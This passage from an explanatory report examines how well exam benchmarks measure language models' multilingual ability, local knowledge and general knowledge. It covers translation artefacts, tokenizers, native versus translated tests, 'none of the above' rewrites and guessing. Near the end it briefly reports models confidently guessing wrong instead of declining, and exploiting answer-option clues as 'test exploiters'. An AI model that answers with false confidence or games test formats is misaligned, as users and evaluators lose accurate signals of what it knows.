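| Aya Vision 8B | 38.6% | 0.4% | 38.2 points |

These gaps are much larger than those for strong models in Spanish and Hindi. Irish has far less written text for a model to learn from, and Tran and colleagues note that, as far as they know, none of the developers claims to support it. But the format changed as well as the language. A model that half understands a multiple-choice question can eliminate options or guess, but it has much less help when it must write an answer.

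The loss was unusually uneven across subjects. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower in Irish on the mathematics, physics and chemistry questions, but one point higher on the art, politics and history questions. If formulas and numbers made science easier to follow in an unfamiliar language, the loss should have been smaller in science. One possible reason for the larger loss is that science answers often depend on a single technical term, and Irish technical terms are probably rare in the training data. One chemistry question, for example, requires the model to identify calcium dicarbide, which is "déchairbíd chailciam" in Irish. The art, politics and history group has only 101 questions in each language, so the exact difference is uncertain.

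Tran and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models transfer less well to Irish, because o4-mini had a larger gap than GPT-4.1. The evidence is thin. It comes mainly from one reasoning model, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (12 to 28 points for o4-mini and 5 to 20 for GPT-4.1).

The paper says that students, unlike the models, do equally well in Irish and English. It infers this from the fact that Ireland runs the exam in both languages, without comparing students' results. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the models' answers, and a native Irish speaker agreed with it on about 83% of a sample of 150, so many individual marks may be wrong. Errors of that size can't explain Aya Vision's near-zero scores, however.

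### Faulty translations and missed answers

Some of the apparent difficulty with a language comes from how the test is marked. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports results on a professionally translated version of MMLU. Models scored 19.8 points higher on the English questions than on the Hindi ones when a program checked for an exact match with the correct letter. When a judge assessed the same answers, the gap shrank to 3.8 points. The judge may have been too generous, but a gap that depends this much on the marking method can't be a simple measure of how well models understand Hindi.

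Reviewers also checked 24 questions in each of several languages. They found major defects in two of the English questions, but in as many as ten of the Chinese and Hindi ones. In some answer options, fractions had turned into dates, so a model could not identify the right answer however well it knew Hindi.

Answers in other languages can also be harder for a program to read. According to *Inspect India Evals* (2026), chat and reasoning models placed the chosen letter inside a longer phrase or explanation in more than 40% of their answers in Indian languages. A program that accepts only a single letter will mark these wrong. Researchers can measure this by reporting how many answers the program couldn't read in each language. Santos and Campelo did this for ENEM and could identify a choice in about 99% of cases in both languages, so missed answers don't explain their results.

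Official bilingual exams have fewer translation errors because students depend on both versions. The large gaps between weaker models' scores on the two language versions of JEE Advanced are therefore better evidence of a real language problem than similar gaps on machine-translated questions.

### Training text and tokens

Models probably do worse in some languages mainly because they were trained on less text in those languages. That text has fewer examples of how words are used, and may not include a particular technical term or fact at all. The losses are smallest in Spanish, larger in Hindi and largest in Irish, which fits this explanation, though the tests also differ in other ways.

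A related cause is the tokenizer, a program that splits the model's input text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build this list mostly from languages common in the training data, so a common English word is usually one token, while a word in another language may become several.

In *KyrgyzLLM-Bench*, Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in Kyrgyz, whose speakers build long words by adding suffixes. For example, "үйүмө" ("to my house") is "үй" (house) with endings for "my" and "to". It also contains two letters, ү and ө, that Russian doesn't use. A tokenizer built mainly for English and Russian may split such a word into fragments that don't match its meaningful parts. The model then has to process more tokens for the same content, and may not recognise that different forms of a word are related.

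Languages with poor tokenization also tend to have limited training text, so the two effects are hard to separate. *SozKZ* (2026), for example, trains small models only on Kazakh, with a tokenizer made for the language. These models differ from general models in both training text and tokenizer, so comparing them can't show which matters more. A better experiment would train two models on identical text with different tokenizers.

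*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* found that models lost more points in Dravidian languages, such as Tamil and Telugu, than in the Indian languages related to Hindi, though the difference was only 0.1 points for Gemma 3 27B. Here too, researchers would need to know how much text in each language the developers trained on to explain the pattern, and few companies disclose this.

### The language a model reasons in

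A model can read a question in one language and work through it in another. Bender and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-R1 often translated ENEM questions without being told to. Reasoning in English might help because most models have seen far more mathematics and science in English. It could also hurt, because a word mistranslated at the start can lead to errors in the reasoning that follows.

The Irish study tests this most directly. Tran and colleagues had a system translate each Irish question into English, had GPT-4.1 answer in English, and had the system translate the answer back into Irish.

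| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 answers the Irish question directly | 58.4% |
| NLLB, a specialised translation model, translates for GPT-4.1 | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1 does its own translation | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 answers the official English question | 71.3% |

When GPT-4.1 did its own translation, it recovered 7.6 of the 12.9 points it had lost in Irish, so it must have understood many of the questions well enough to translate them but failed to solve or answer them when it worked directly in Irish. The other 5.3 points are probably due to errors in translating the question or the answer. When NLLB did the translation, its mistakes left GPT-4.1 with a lower score than it got on the original Irish.

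Translating a question makes the model go over it before answering, which might itself improve the score, and the experiment doesn't control for this. Asking GPT-4.1 to restate each question in Irish before answering would test whether the extra step alone helps.

Telling a model to translate first seems to help less, since English instructions raised the average score on CSAT mathematics by only about half a question. The models tested were already good at Korean mathematics, so they had less room to improve than GPT-4.1 did in Irish.

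Instructions to reason in the other language can even lower accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* reports that when a translated instruction told Qwen2.5-VL 7B to think step by step, its accuracy fell in four of six Indian languages but hardly changed in English. The paper tested this with only one small model and one instruction, and the longer replies may also have made the answers harder to extract. Bharti and colleagues, by contrast, found large improvements in Hindi with bigger models.

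The same study found that about 32% of the words in Llama 4 Maverick's replies in Indian languages were English. This model also gave the most consistent answers across languages. It may have done much of its reasoning in English whatever the language of the question, but Indian science teaching also uses many English technical terms. Even a reply entirely in Hindi wouldn't fully show how the model reached its answer.

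### What a small gap leaves untested

When a model scores almost the same in two languages on a multiple-choice exam, it can evidently read standard written questions in both and apply what it knows. But the totals can be similar even if some questions become easier and others harder, so a user with one particular question could still get a different answer in each language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how difficult MMLU questions are for models in English and in translation, after allowing for each model's overall ability. On average, 31.8% of the questions tested were significantly easier or harder in translation, and in Swahili the share was 69%.

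A small gap between a model's scores in English and another language also means less when the scores are close to 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 got a perfect score on the November 2026 Korean language paper, so it couldn't have scored higher on an English version even if it were better in English.

Multiple-choice exams also don't test writing. In the Irish study, GPT-4.1 wrote its answer mainly in Irish 87% of the time, and the other three models checked did so less than 80% of the time. The check identified only the language, not whether the Irish was natural or grammatical.

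Exam questions are carefully edited and contain all the necessary information. In conversation, a model also has to handle spelling mistakes, slang, missing details and references to earlier remarks, and it needs to recognise when it hasn't understood. The models in the Irish study reported average confidence of more than 80%, but all of them answered fewer than 60% of the Irish questions correctly.

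These tests also mostly leave out dialect, because national exams generally use the standard written language. UNED's questions are in the Spanish of Spain, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it would understand someone from Buenos Aires or rural Guatemala. Researchers could test this by having local speakers rewrite the questions in their own dialects without changing the content.

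## What do exams written in a language show that translated tests miss?

Exams written in a country include questions about its history, laws and literature, which a translated American test mostly lacks. They also contain no translation errors. Models do noticeably worse on the most local questions than on well-documented facts about the same countries. But much of any school exam covers material taught almost everywhere, and such an exam can rank models in nearly the same order as a translated test. A high score on a native exam is therefore not, by itself, evidence of local knowledge.

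### American questions in other languages

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of MMLU depends on a particular culture. Two hundred annotators read 2,850 of MMLU's English questions, 50 from each subject. At least three annotators marked whether each question required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them agreed on one of these labels.

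By this standard, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. The share of sensitive questions was highest in the humanities, at 68%, and about 3% in science and mathematics. Among those tied to a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Among those tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.3% Latin American culture. Every question in the "moral scenarios" subject counted as sensitive because the instructions refer to moral standards in the United States, which a model still has to apply when it receives the questions in Portuguese.

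Translation also adds problems. Singh and colleagues prepared MMLU in 41 other languages, starting with Google Translate and using human translations where they could. Professional reviewers in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish changed 38.5% of the machine translations they checked. Some changes only made the text more fluent, so the share with real errors was lower.

Poor translation can raise scores. On culturally sensitive questions in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with the machine translation than with the human one. Singh and colleagues suggest that much of the models' Yoruba training text was machine-translated. If so, a machine-translated test could overstate how well a model understands the Yoruba that people write.

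The researchers also checked whether culturally sensitive questions change how models rank. They ranked 14 models on all the annotated questions, then separately on the culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic ones. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total. On the agnostic questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total. In Portuguese, several models moved one or two places on the sensitive questions, and none moved on the agnostic ones.

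These figures probably exaggerate the effect of culture. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. The two kinds of question also cover different subjects. About 82% of the sensitive questions come from the humanities and social sciences, while 45% of the agnostic ones come from science and mathematics. A model could rank higher on the sensitive questions because it is better at history than at algebra, regardless of its knowledge of the United States.

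### Local exams from 52 countries

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 1,926 existing exams, instead of translating a test. The exams include school and university exams, national entrance exams, and tests for professional certificates and for licences to drive a car or pilot a boat. About 40% of the questions come from earlier benchmarks. Native speakers checked the newly collected ones against the original documents and removed any that needed an image or table.

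The researchers sorted the exams by how much their content depends on a region:

| Label | Typical content | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Mathematics, physics | 34.4% |
| Region-implicit | Business studies, world history | 30.4% |
| Region-explicit | Local law, professional licences | 18.8% |
| Cultural | A country's own history | 16.4% |

About a third of the questions in a collection designed to capture regional knowledge don't require any. GPT-4o answered 77.3% of a sample of 22,635 questions correctly when given five solved examples. Of the three kinds of question with regional content, it did worst on cultural questions, followed by region-explicit ones. In Greek, it scored 71.3% overall but 54.1% on medical licensing questions. In Persian, it scored 43.2% on professional certificates and more than 66% in geography and sociology.

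It is hard to tell how much of this is due to missing local knowledge. GPT-4o also did badly in mathematics and chemistry, which have little or no regional content, and a medical licensing exam would be difficult in any country. The researchers labelled whole exams rather than single questions, so a question about basic anatomy on a Greek medical exam gets the same label as one about Greek prescribing rules.

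History allows a fairer comparison because the subject stays the same. Romanou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores on exams about a region's own history with its scores on that region's general history exams. It did better on general history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. This suggests a gap in local knowledge, though the exams on local history may also require more detailed knowledge.

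### Facts found mainly in local sources

For *INCLUDE-2.0*, the successor to this benchmark, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages. They had GPT-5.5 translate each question into English and label it as one of four kinds. One kind has the same answer everywhere, like a physics problem. Another concerns rules that vary by country, such as speed limits. The language of these questions may not settle the answer, since a question in Portuguese could be about the law of Brazil or of Portugal.

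The other two kinds both concern fixed facts about a place. Major English-language reference works cover facts such as famous wars and national leaders. Other facts, about a traditional instrument or a minor historical figure for example, appear mainly in local sources. These are the results for four commercial models, with each question in its original language:

| Model | Same answer everywhere | Rules that vary by country | Widely documented facts | Facts mainly in local sources |
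|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.4% | 62.5% |

On average, these models scored 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented ones. The gap for open models was 14.4 points. On 13.6% of the questions about regional facts, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. These failures were concentrated in a few countries, including Ghana, where the share was 34%, and Nigeria, where it was 30%. Translated MMLU can't reveal such gaps because it has hardly any questions about these places.

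The labels are fairly reliable. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 agreed with two human annotators about 80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 76% of the time. A more serious problem is that facts few people have written about may also be facts few people know. Testing people from each country on the same questions would show which facts are common knowledge there.

Scores also depend on the language of the question. On questions with regional content, the four commercial models scored 4 to 10 points higher in the original language than in English, while 18 of 20 open models did better in English. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the wars, leaders, national parks and monuments of nine countries, not including Brazil, and found that older models often answered more accurately in English than in the country's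 own language. GPT-4 answered 96% of the monument questions correctly in English but 81% in Chinese.

Tanwar and colleagues wrote their questions in English and translated them into other languages, while INCLUDE-2.0 translated questions from other languages into English. In both studies, the strongest models did better in the original language, so meaning lost in translation may explain part of both results. It can't explain why most open models did better on the questions translated into English, probably because they are weaker in the original languages.

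### Do native and translated tests rank models alike?

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested whether translated MMLU can stand in for a native test. They gave 29 models native tests in five languages and MMLU translated into the same languages with DeepL. One native test, Skolprov, includes questions from Sweden's university-entrance exam. The others are Estonian school exams, the Estonian and Lithuanian parts of INCLUDE, quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster NRK, Danish citizenship and residence tests, and SwedishFacts, a set of questions about people and events in Sweden.

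They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau (τ), which considers every possible pair of models and counts how often both tests put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a native test ranks four models A, B, C, D and a translated test ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings differ only in the order of B and C, so five of the six pairs are in the same order and Kendall's τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0 and reversed ones give −1. The researchers used the tau-b version, which adjusts for ties.

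| Native test | Questions | Culturally sensitive | τ with translated MMLU | 95% interval | Top-five models in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 545 | 14% | 0.89 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 5 |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 534 | 69% | 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.93 | 5 |
| NRK quizzes (Norwegian) | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.92 | 4 |
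| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 95% | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.90 | 3 |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 224 | 17% | 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.83 | 3 |
| SwedishFacts | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 | 0.25 to 0.74 | 3 |

Twenty-nine models form 406 pairs. If ties are ignored, Skolprov and translated MMLU rank the models in opposite order in roughly 22 of those pairs, while SwedishFacts and translated MMLU do so in roughly 99.

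The amount of local content in a test doesn't predict very well how closely its ranking of models matches the ranking from translated MMLU. Most of the Norwegian quiz questions are culturally sensitive, yet they rank the models much as translated MMLU does. A model that has learned more facts in general has probably learned more about Norway too. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has little culturally sensitive content and matches less closely, but it is also the smallest test, so its ranking is the least precise.

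Thellmann and colleagues also split translated MMLU into equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic questions. The models ranked very similarly on both halves, with τ between 0.91 and 0.94. This is close to what Singh and colleagues found, although they emphasised the changes in rank. If 14 models move 7.3 places in total, between four and seven of their 91 pairs have changed order, which gives a τ of 0.84 to 0.92. Most of those changes were between models next to each other in the ranking.

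### Allowing for general ability

Strong models do well on almost any test, so two tests can rank models alike without having much in common. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether translated MMLU helps to predict a native score once a model's size and reading ability are known. They measured reading with Belebele, a comprehension test that exists in all five languages, and fitted two equations for each native test:

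native score = b₀ + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × reading score

native score = b₀ + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × reading score + b₃ × translated MMLU score

If the second equation fits much better, the translated test captures something that model size and reading ability don't. The table gives each equation's R², the share of the variation in models' native scores that it explains. The fourth column shows roughly how much of the variation that the first equation leaves unexplained is explained by the second.

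| Native test | R² without MMLU | R² with MMLU | Share of remainder explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.984 | 90% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.890 | 0.965 | 70% | Robust |
| NRK quizzes | 0.934 | 0.975 | 60% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.954 | 0.979 | 55% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.818 | 0.877 | 30% | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.951 | 0.960 | 20% | Marginal |
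| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.388 | 5% | None |

The researchers called a result robust if it was statistically significant and stayed so when they left out any one of 17 model families. The Danish result lost significance when they left out any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen families, so it depends on which models they tested.

They then added each model's score on the original English MMLU to both equations. Translated MMLU still improved the predictions for every native test except SwedishFacts. The agreement therefore doesn't come only from the models' familiarity with MMLU's content in English.

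Even before MMLU is added to the analysis, model size and reading ability account for only 35% of the differences in SwedishFacts scores, compared with at least 82% for every other test. Knowledge of Swedish people and events may vary between models for reasons that the other measures don't capture, such as how much Swedish text each developer included in training.

### What the agreement means

A native exam based on a school curriculum may rank models much as translated MMLU does. Models' scores on the English version of Spain's UNED access exam closely tracked their MMLU scores. Someone who only wants to separate strong models from weak ones might therefore learn little more from a native exam than from a decent translation. An exam written by local teachers also doesn't necessarily test local knowledge, since questions about cell division or quadratic equations test much the same knowledge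 in Estonia as in the United States.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the models range from 0.4 to 123 billion parameters, which makes it easy for two tests to rank them similarly. Thellmann and colleagues group the models into four size classes, and 315 of the 406 pairs consist of models from different classes. If two tests always ranked the larger class higher but agreed only by chance within each class, their τ would still be about 0.78. The actual rankings don't follow size that closely, but a τ of 0.89 is clearly less impressive than it first appears.

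Skolprov and translated MMLU agree less at the top of the ranking, which matters most to someone choosing a model. They have the same top five models, but only one model is in the top three on both.

Only 80 of Skolprov's 545 questions come from Högskoleprovet, the Swedish university-entrance exam. Another 340 come from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and audiologists, and 125 from a test in mathematics and physics. MMLU has several medical subjects, so close agreement between it and Skolprov is unsurprising. The Estonian exams are better evidence about school subjects, although 30% of their questions test Estonian as a second language.

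SwedishFacts is the only test without answer options. A model has to produce the name or date itself, so the low agreement could come from the format as well as the content. A multiple-choice version of the same questions would help separate the two. The study also covers only five northern European languages, all written in the Latin alphabet, and one program produced all the translations. The results could be quite different for Portuguese, Chinese or Korean.

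A translated test can rank models in exactly the same order as an exam written in the language and still miss a weakness they all share. If every model scored 15 points lower on local facts than on general ones, the ranking would stay the same and the translated test would not show the gap. A translated test can also miss an improvement in a single model. When Maritaca AI trained a large Llama model further on Portuguese text, the model's scores rose mainly on datasets originally written in Portuguese.

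### Brazilian humanities and "cultural fluency"

Models do very well on the humanities questions in Brazil's entrance exams, and Godoy concludes that they have acquired "cultural fluency" without any special training. He also writes that they understand Machado de Assis, the nineteenth-century Brazilian novelist, and Brazil's constitutional history as readily as Shakespeare and American civics, but Alvorada-Bench can't support that comparison because it has no matching set of questions on English literature or American government.

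It also doesn't give separate scores for Brazilian and general content. The human sciences area includes Greek philosophy, the world wars and physical geography as well as the history of Brazil. The 20 models averaged 93.9% in this area. Suppose a fifth of the questions require knowledge of Brazil and the models answer 97.5% of the others correctly. Their accuracy on the Brazilian questions would then be:

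(93.9 − 0.8 × 97.5) ÷ 0.2 = 79.5%

An average close to 94% is therefore consistent with a gap of 18 points, a much smaller gap, or no gap.

The most obvious remedy is to score questions with Brazil-specific content separately. BLUEX already labels these questions in the USP and UNICAMP exams. INCLUDE-2.0 has 425 questions from Brazil, but only 176 have regional content. If a model answered 80% of those 176 correctly, its score would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

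The Brazilian and general questions would also need to be equally hard. For ENEM, researchers could use Inep's difficulty estimates to compare questions on Brazilian and world history that students found equally difficult. If models did as well on the Brazilian ones, that would be good evidence that the models' knowledge of Brazilian history is as good as their knowledge of world history. The questions should also come from exams held after the models were trained, because some of the older ones may have been in the training data, as Godoy acknowledges.

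Some questions about Brazil mainly test reading. ENEM often includes questions about the meaning of a passage from a poem, a law or a historian, which a good reader can answer from the passage. Researchers could identify these questions by giving the exam to students in Portugal, who read the language but did not attend Brazilian schools. If most of them answered a question correctly, that would suggest it tests reading more than cultural knowledge.

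Even a good score on the remaining questions would mainly show that a model knows the parts of Brazilian culture that schools teach. Textbooks, newspapers and exam-preparation sites all cover that material, so it is probably among the easiest for a model to learn. To show cultural fluency, researchers would also need to ask about less documented subjects, such as regional festivals and cooking, and have the model answer in its own words. They would also need to test how the model uses this knowledge, for instance whether it catches an allusion to a samba lyric or can tell when a polite Brazilian "maybe" means no.

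## Does a high exam score show general knowledge?

A high exam score is good evidence that a model can answer most questions of the kind examiners set. It is weaker evidence that the model's knowledge covers the whole subject, that it answers correctly every time, or that it can detect gaps in its knowledge. Even the best models of late 2026 sometimes fail easy tasks on repeated attempts, and some give wrong answers to many questions they could have declined to answer.

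### From the score to the subject

A score of 90% shows that a model has a good general education only if its correct answers come from knowledge rather than luck or clues in the options, the questions represent the subject fairly, and the model would do as well on another day or with different wording. These are questions of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Thellmann and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found widespread threats to construct validity.

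ENEM's human sciences paper has only about 11 items for each of its four subjects, so whole centuries of history go without a question. This matters fairly little for students, who have to study most of the syllabus because they don't know which topics will come up. The topics on the paper can therefore stand for the rest.

Students also practise on past papers, but only have time for so many. A model's training data may include every paper since the exam began, with several worked solutions to each. The model could therefore be much stronger on the topics that examiners return to every year. Suppose examiners draw nearly all their questions from 60% of a syllabus. A model that knows 95% of that part and 50% of the rest would score about 95%, but its knowledge of the whole syllabus would be:

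0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

A new exam paper wouldn't reveal gaps in a model's knowledge of the rarely tested parts of the syllabus, because it would draw on the same topics as past papers. Heavily drilled students can have the same gaps. Models also learn from textbooks, encyclopedias and research papers, so in many areas they know far more than any school exam covers, but the exam score can't show where that knowledge stops. To find out, researchers would have to write questions on the parts that examiners rarely use.

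### Removing the remembered answer

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tried to separate recall from understanding by replacing the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. In the ENEM question about fossil fuels and the carbon cycle, for example, this would remove the option about more carbon in the atmosphere. A model that had memorised that answer could no longer choose it and would have to rule out the other four options.

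They tested 16 models on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 of the unpublished UNED questions from Spain. The models had to reply with only a letter. These are the results for each test in its original language:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, changed | UNED, original | UNED, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
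| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 77% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |
| Average of all 16 | 66% | 30% | 69% | 38% |

The researchers report the loss as a share of each model's original score:

relative loss = (original accuracy − changed accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

By this measure, the models lost an average of 57% (about 36 percentage points) on MMLU and 50% (about 31 points) on the UNED questions.

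Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on memorised material. They note that the loss was larger on the public MMLU than on the private UNED questions. That fits their explanation, but the two tests also differ in subjects and difficulty. They also expected larger losses in each test's original language, since models are more likely to have seen that version. Instead, the average loss was slightly larger in the translated version of each test, by less than two percentage points.

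They also argue that the most accurate models may not be the best at reasoning, because changing the questions reduced DeepSeek-R1 70B's accuracy by a smaller proportion than o3-mini's on the English versions of both tests. This was partly because DeepSeek-R1 70B started with a lower score. On the Spanish versions, its accuracy fell by a larger proportion than o3-mini's, and o3-mini had the highest accuracy on the changed questions in both languages on both tests.

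### Is the changed question just harder?

People also find these questions harder. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42%, a relative loss of 32%, when "none of the above" was the correct answer. When Tam and colleagues made a similar change to MMLU, most of their 28 models lost 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger models, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, a relative loss of 28%. The students and models answered different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a loss of about a third doesn't prove that a test-taker was reciting memorised answers.

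Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" also spoils some questions. An ENEM item about swimming pools asks which of five designs needs the least tiling. When the correct design is removed, one of the remaining four needs the least, so "None of the other answers" is wrong. An MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. Without the correct option, "a fetus", many people would reasonably choose "an embryo".

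Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to select questions suited to the change, and it accepted 73% of those in science and mathematics but only 50% in social sciences. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed only questions whose options already included a phrase such as "none of the above", which left about 95% of MMLU. Many of the second group's changed questions may therefore have no clear answer.

Weak models also seem to avoid the new option. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the changed MMLU questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from other exams that this option is rarely correct. If so, part of the drop in scores reflects a test-taking habit more than a lack of knowledge.

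An experiment by Tam and colleagues supports this. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on questions that included "None of the above". Its accuracy doubled from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct, but hardly changed on ordinary questions (from 63.2% to 63.6%). The training evidently taught the model to use the option without adding much knowledge. It also led the model to choose the option too often, since accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "None of the above" was a wrong answer.

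A smaller medical study avoids the problem of spoiled questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a clinician check 100 changed questions and kept the 68 for which "None of the other answers" was definitely correct. They also told the models to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81% to 43%. The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, still fell, but by much less than Llama's.

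Part of the remaining loss may come from how models choose answers. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option (2024)* proposes that they select the best available option without checking whether it is right. That works well on an ordinary exam, but such a model will also choose an answer when every option is wrong, even though it may have considerable knowledge of the subject.

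The results by subject fit this explanation. On the Spanish UNED questions, o3-mini's score, adjusted for guessing, fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.98 in mathematics and from 0.56 to 0.08 in literature. A calculated answer can be compared with the listed options to find out whether it is missing, while a literature question often requires judging which description fits a book best.

### Do newer models still have the problem?

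Some newer models still have trouble with "none of the above", though the evidence is less direct. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had each model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that this option became correct, then answer its own rewritten question. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71.

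The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.21, so the exact order is uncertain. A low score could also mean that the model wrote a bad question. If it accidentally left a correct option in place and then chose it, that would count as a failure. A person would need to check the rewritten questions to find out how often this happened.

Other models choose "none of the above" too often. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters (2025)*, reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Models without built-in reasoning chose it 30% of the time. A test that depends on this option can therefore underestimate both models that avoid it and models that overuse it.

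Removing the options altogether is a simpler check. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* compares answers to medical questions with and without options. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7% with them and 88.9% without, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.4% with them and 80.9% without. Neither model's score seems to depend much on the options, so most of their correct answers probably come from knowledge they can produce unaided. This is better evidence about knowledge than the "none of the above" results, because the task is natural and there are no misleading options. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on a full national exam with current models.

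### Guessing when wrong answers cost nothing

ENEM and the CSAT don't deduct marks for wrong answers, so a test-taker should answer every question. With five options, a model that knows 87.5% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 90% on average:

accuracy = known + (1 − known) ÷ 5 = 0.875 + 0.125 ÷ 5 = 0.90

Few guesses are completely random, however, because a test-taker can often rule out some options. The more options a model can eliminate on the questions it doesn't know, the less it has to know to score 90%:

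| Wrong options eliminated | Chance of guessing correctly | Share known for a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 33% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 80.0% |

Eliminating options takes some knowledge too, so the table slightly understates what the model has learned. But options can also contain clues unrelated to the subject. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers (2025)*, models received only the answer options. GPT-5 still chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. It may have chosen an option because it was more precise than the others, or inferred the likely question from the options, which would require some knowledge of science.

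Examiners can remove the benefit of random guessing by deducting a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer on a five-option test. Suppose a model answers 175 of 200 questions correctly without guessing, then guesses the other 25 and gets 5 right and 20 wrong. The penalty deducts 5 marks and lowers its score from 180 to 175, the number it answered correctly without guessing. It would also have scored 175 by leaving the 25 questions blank, so guessing gives it no advantage.

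When an exam doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model that declines to answer when unsure can lose a lot of marks. On the 2026 CSAT mathematics papers, for example, the free version of ChatGPT scored 70%, although 94% of the answers it gave were correct.

### What a model does when it doesn't know

Outside an exam, it matters whether a model admits when it doesn't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Astra also had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can know a lot and still guess often.

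An ordinary exam can't detect this tendency. Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. The first attempts 59% of the remaining questions and gets them wrong, like GPT-6.2 Astra, while the second attempts only 10% of them:

| | Frequent guesser | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 24 | 4 |
| Declined | 16 | 36 |
| Share of given answers that are correct | 71% | 94% |
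| Expected score on a five-option exam, if both guess every unknown answer | 68% | 68% |

Someone who asks these models for facts would find the cautious one far more trustworthy, but the exam gives them the same score. A model may answer wrongly because it is guessing or because it learned something false, and a count of wrong answers can't distinguish the two.

Researchers could add an "I don't know" option to an entrance exam and report correct, wrong and declined answers separately. Some general benchmarks already do something similar. The overall index Artificial Analysis (2026) updated in October weights AA-Omniscience accuracy at 10% and avoiding wrong answers at 5%. Artificial Analysis also tests a different kind of model on multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, and checks whether decisions stay the same when it moves or rewords the options.

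### Right once and right every time

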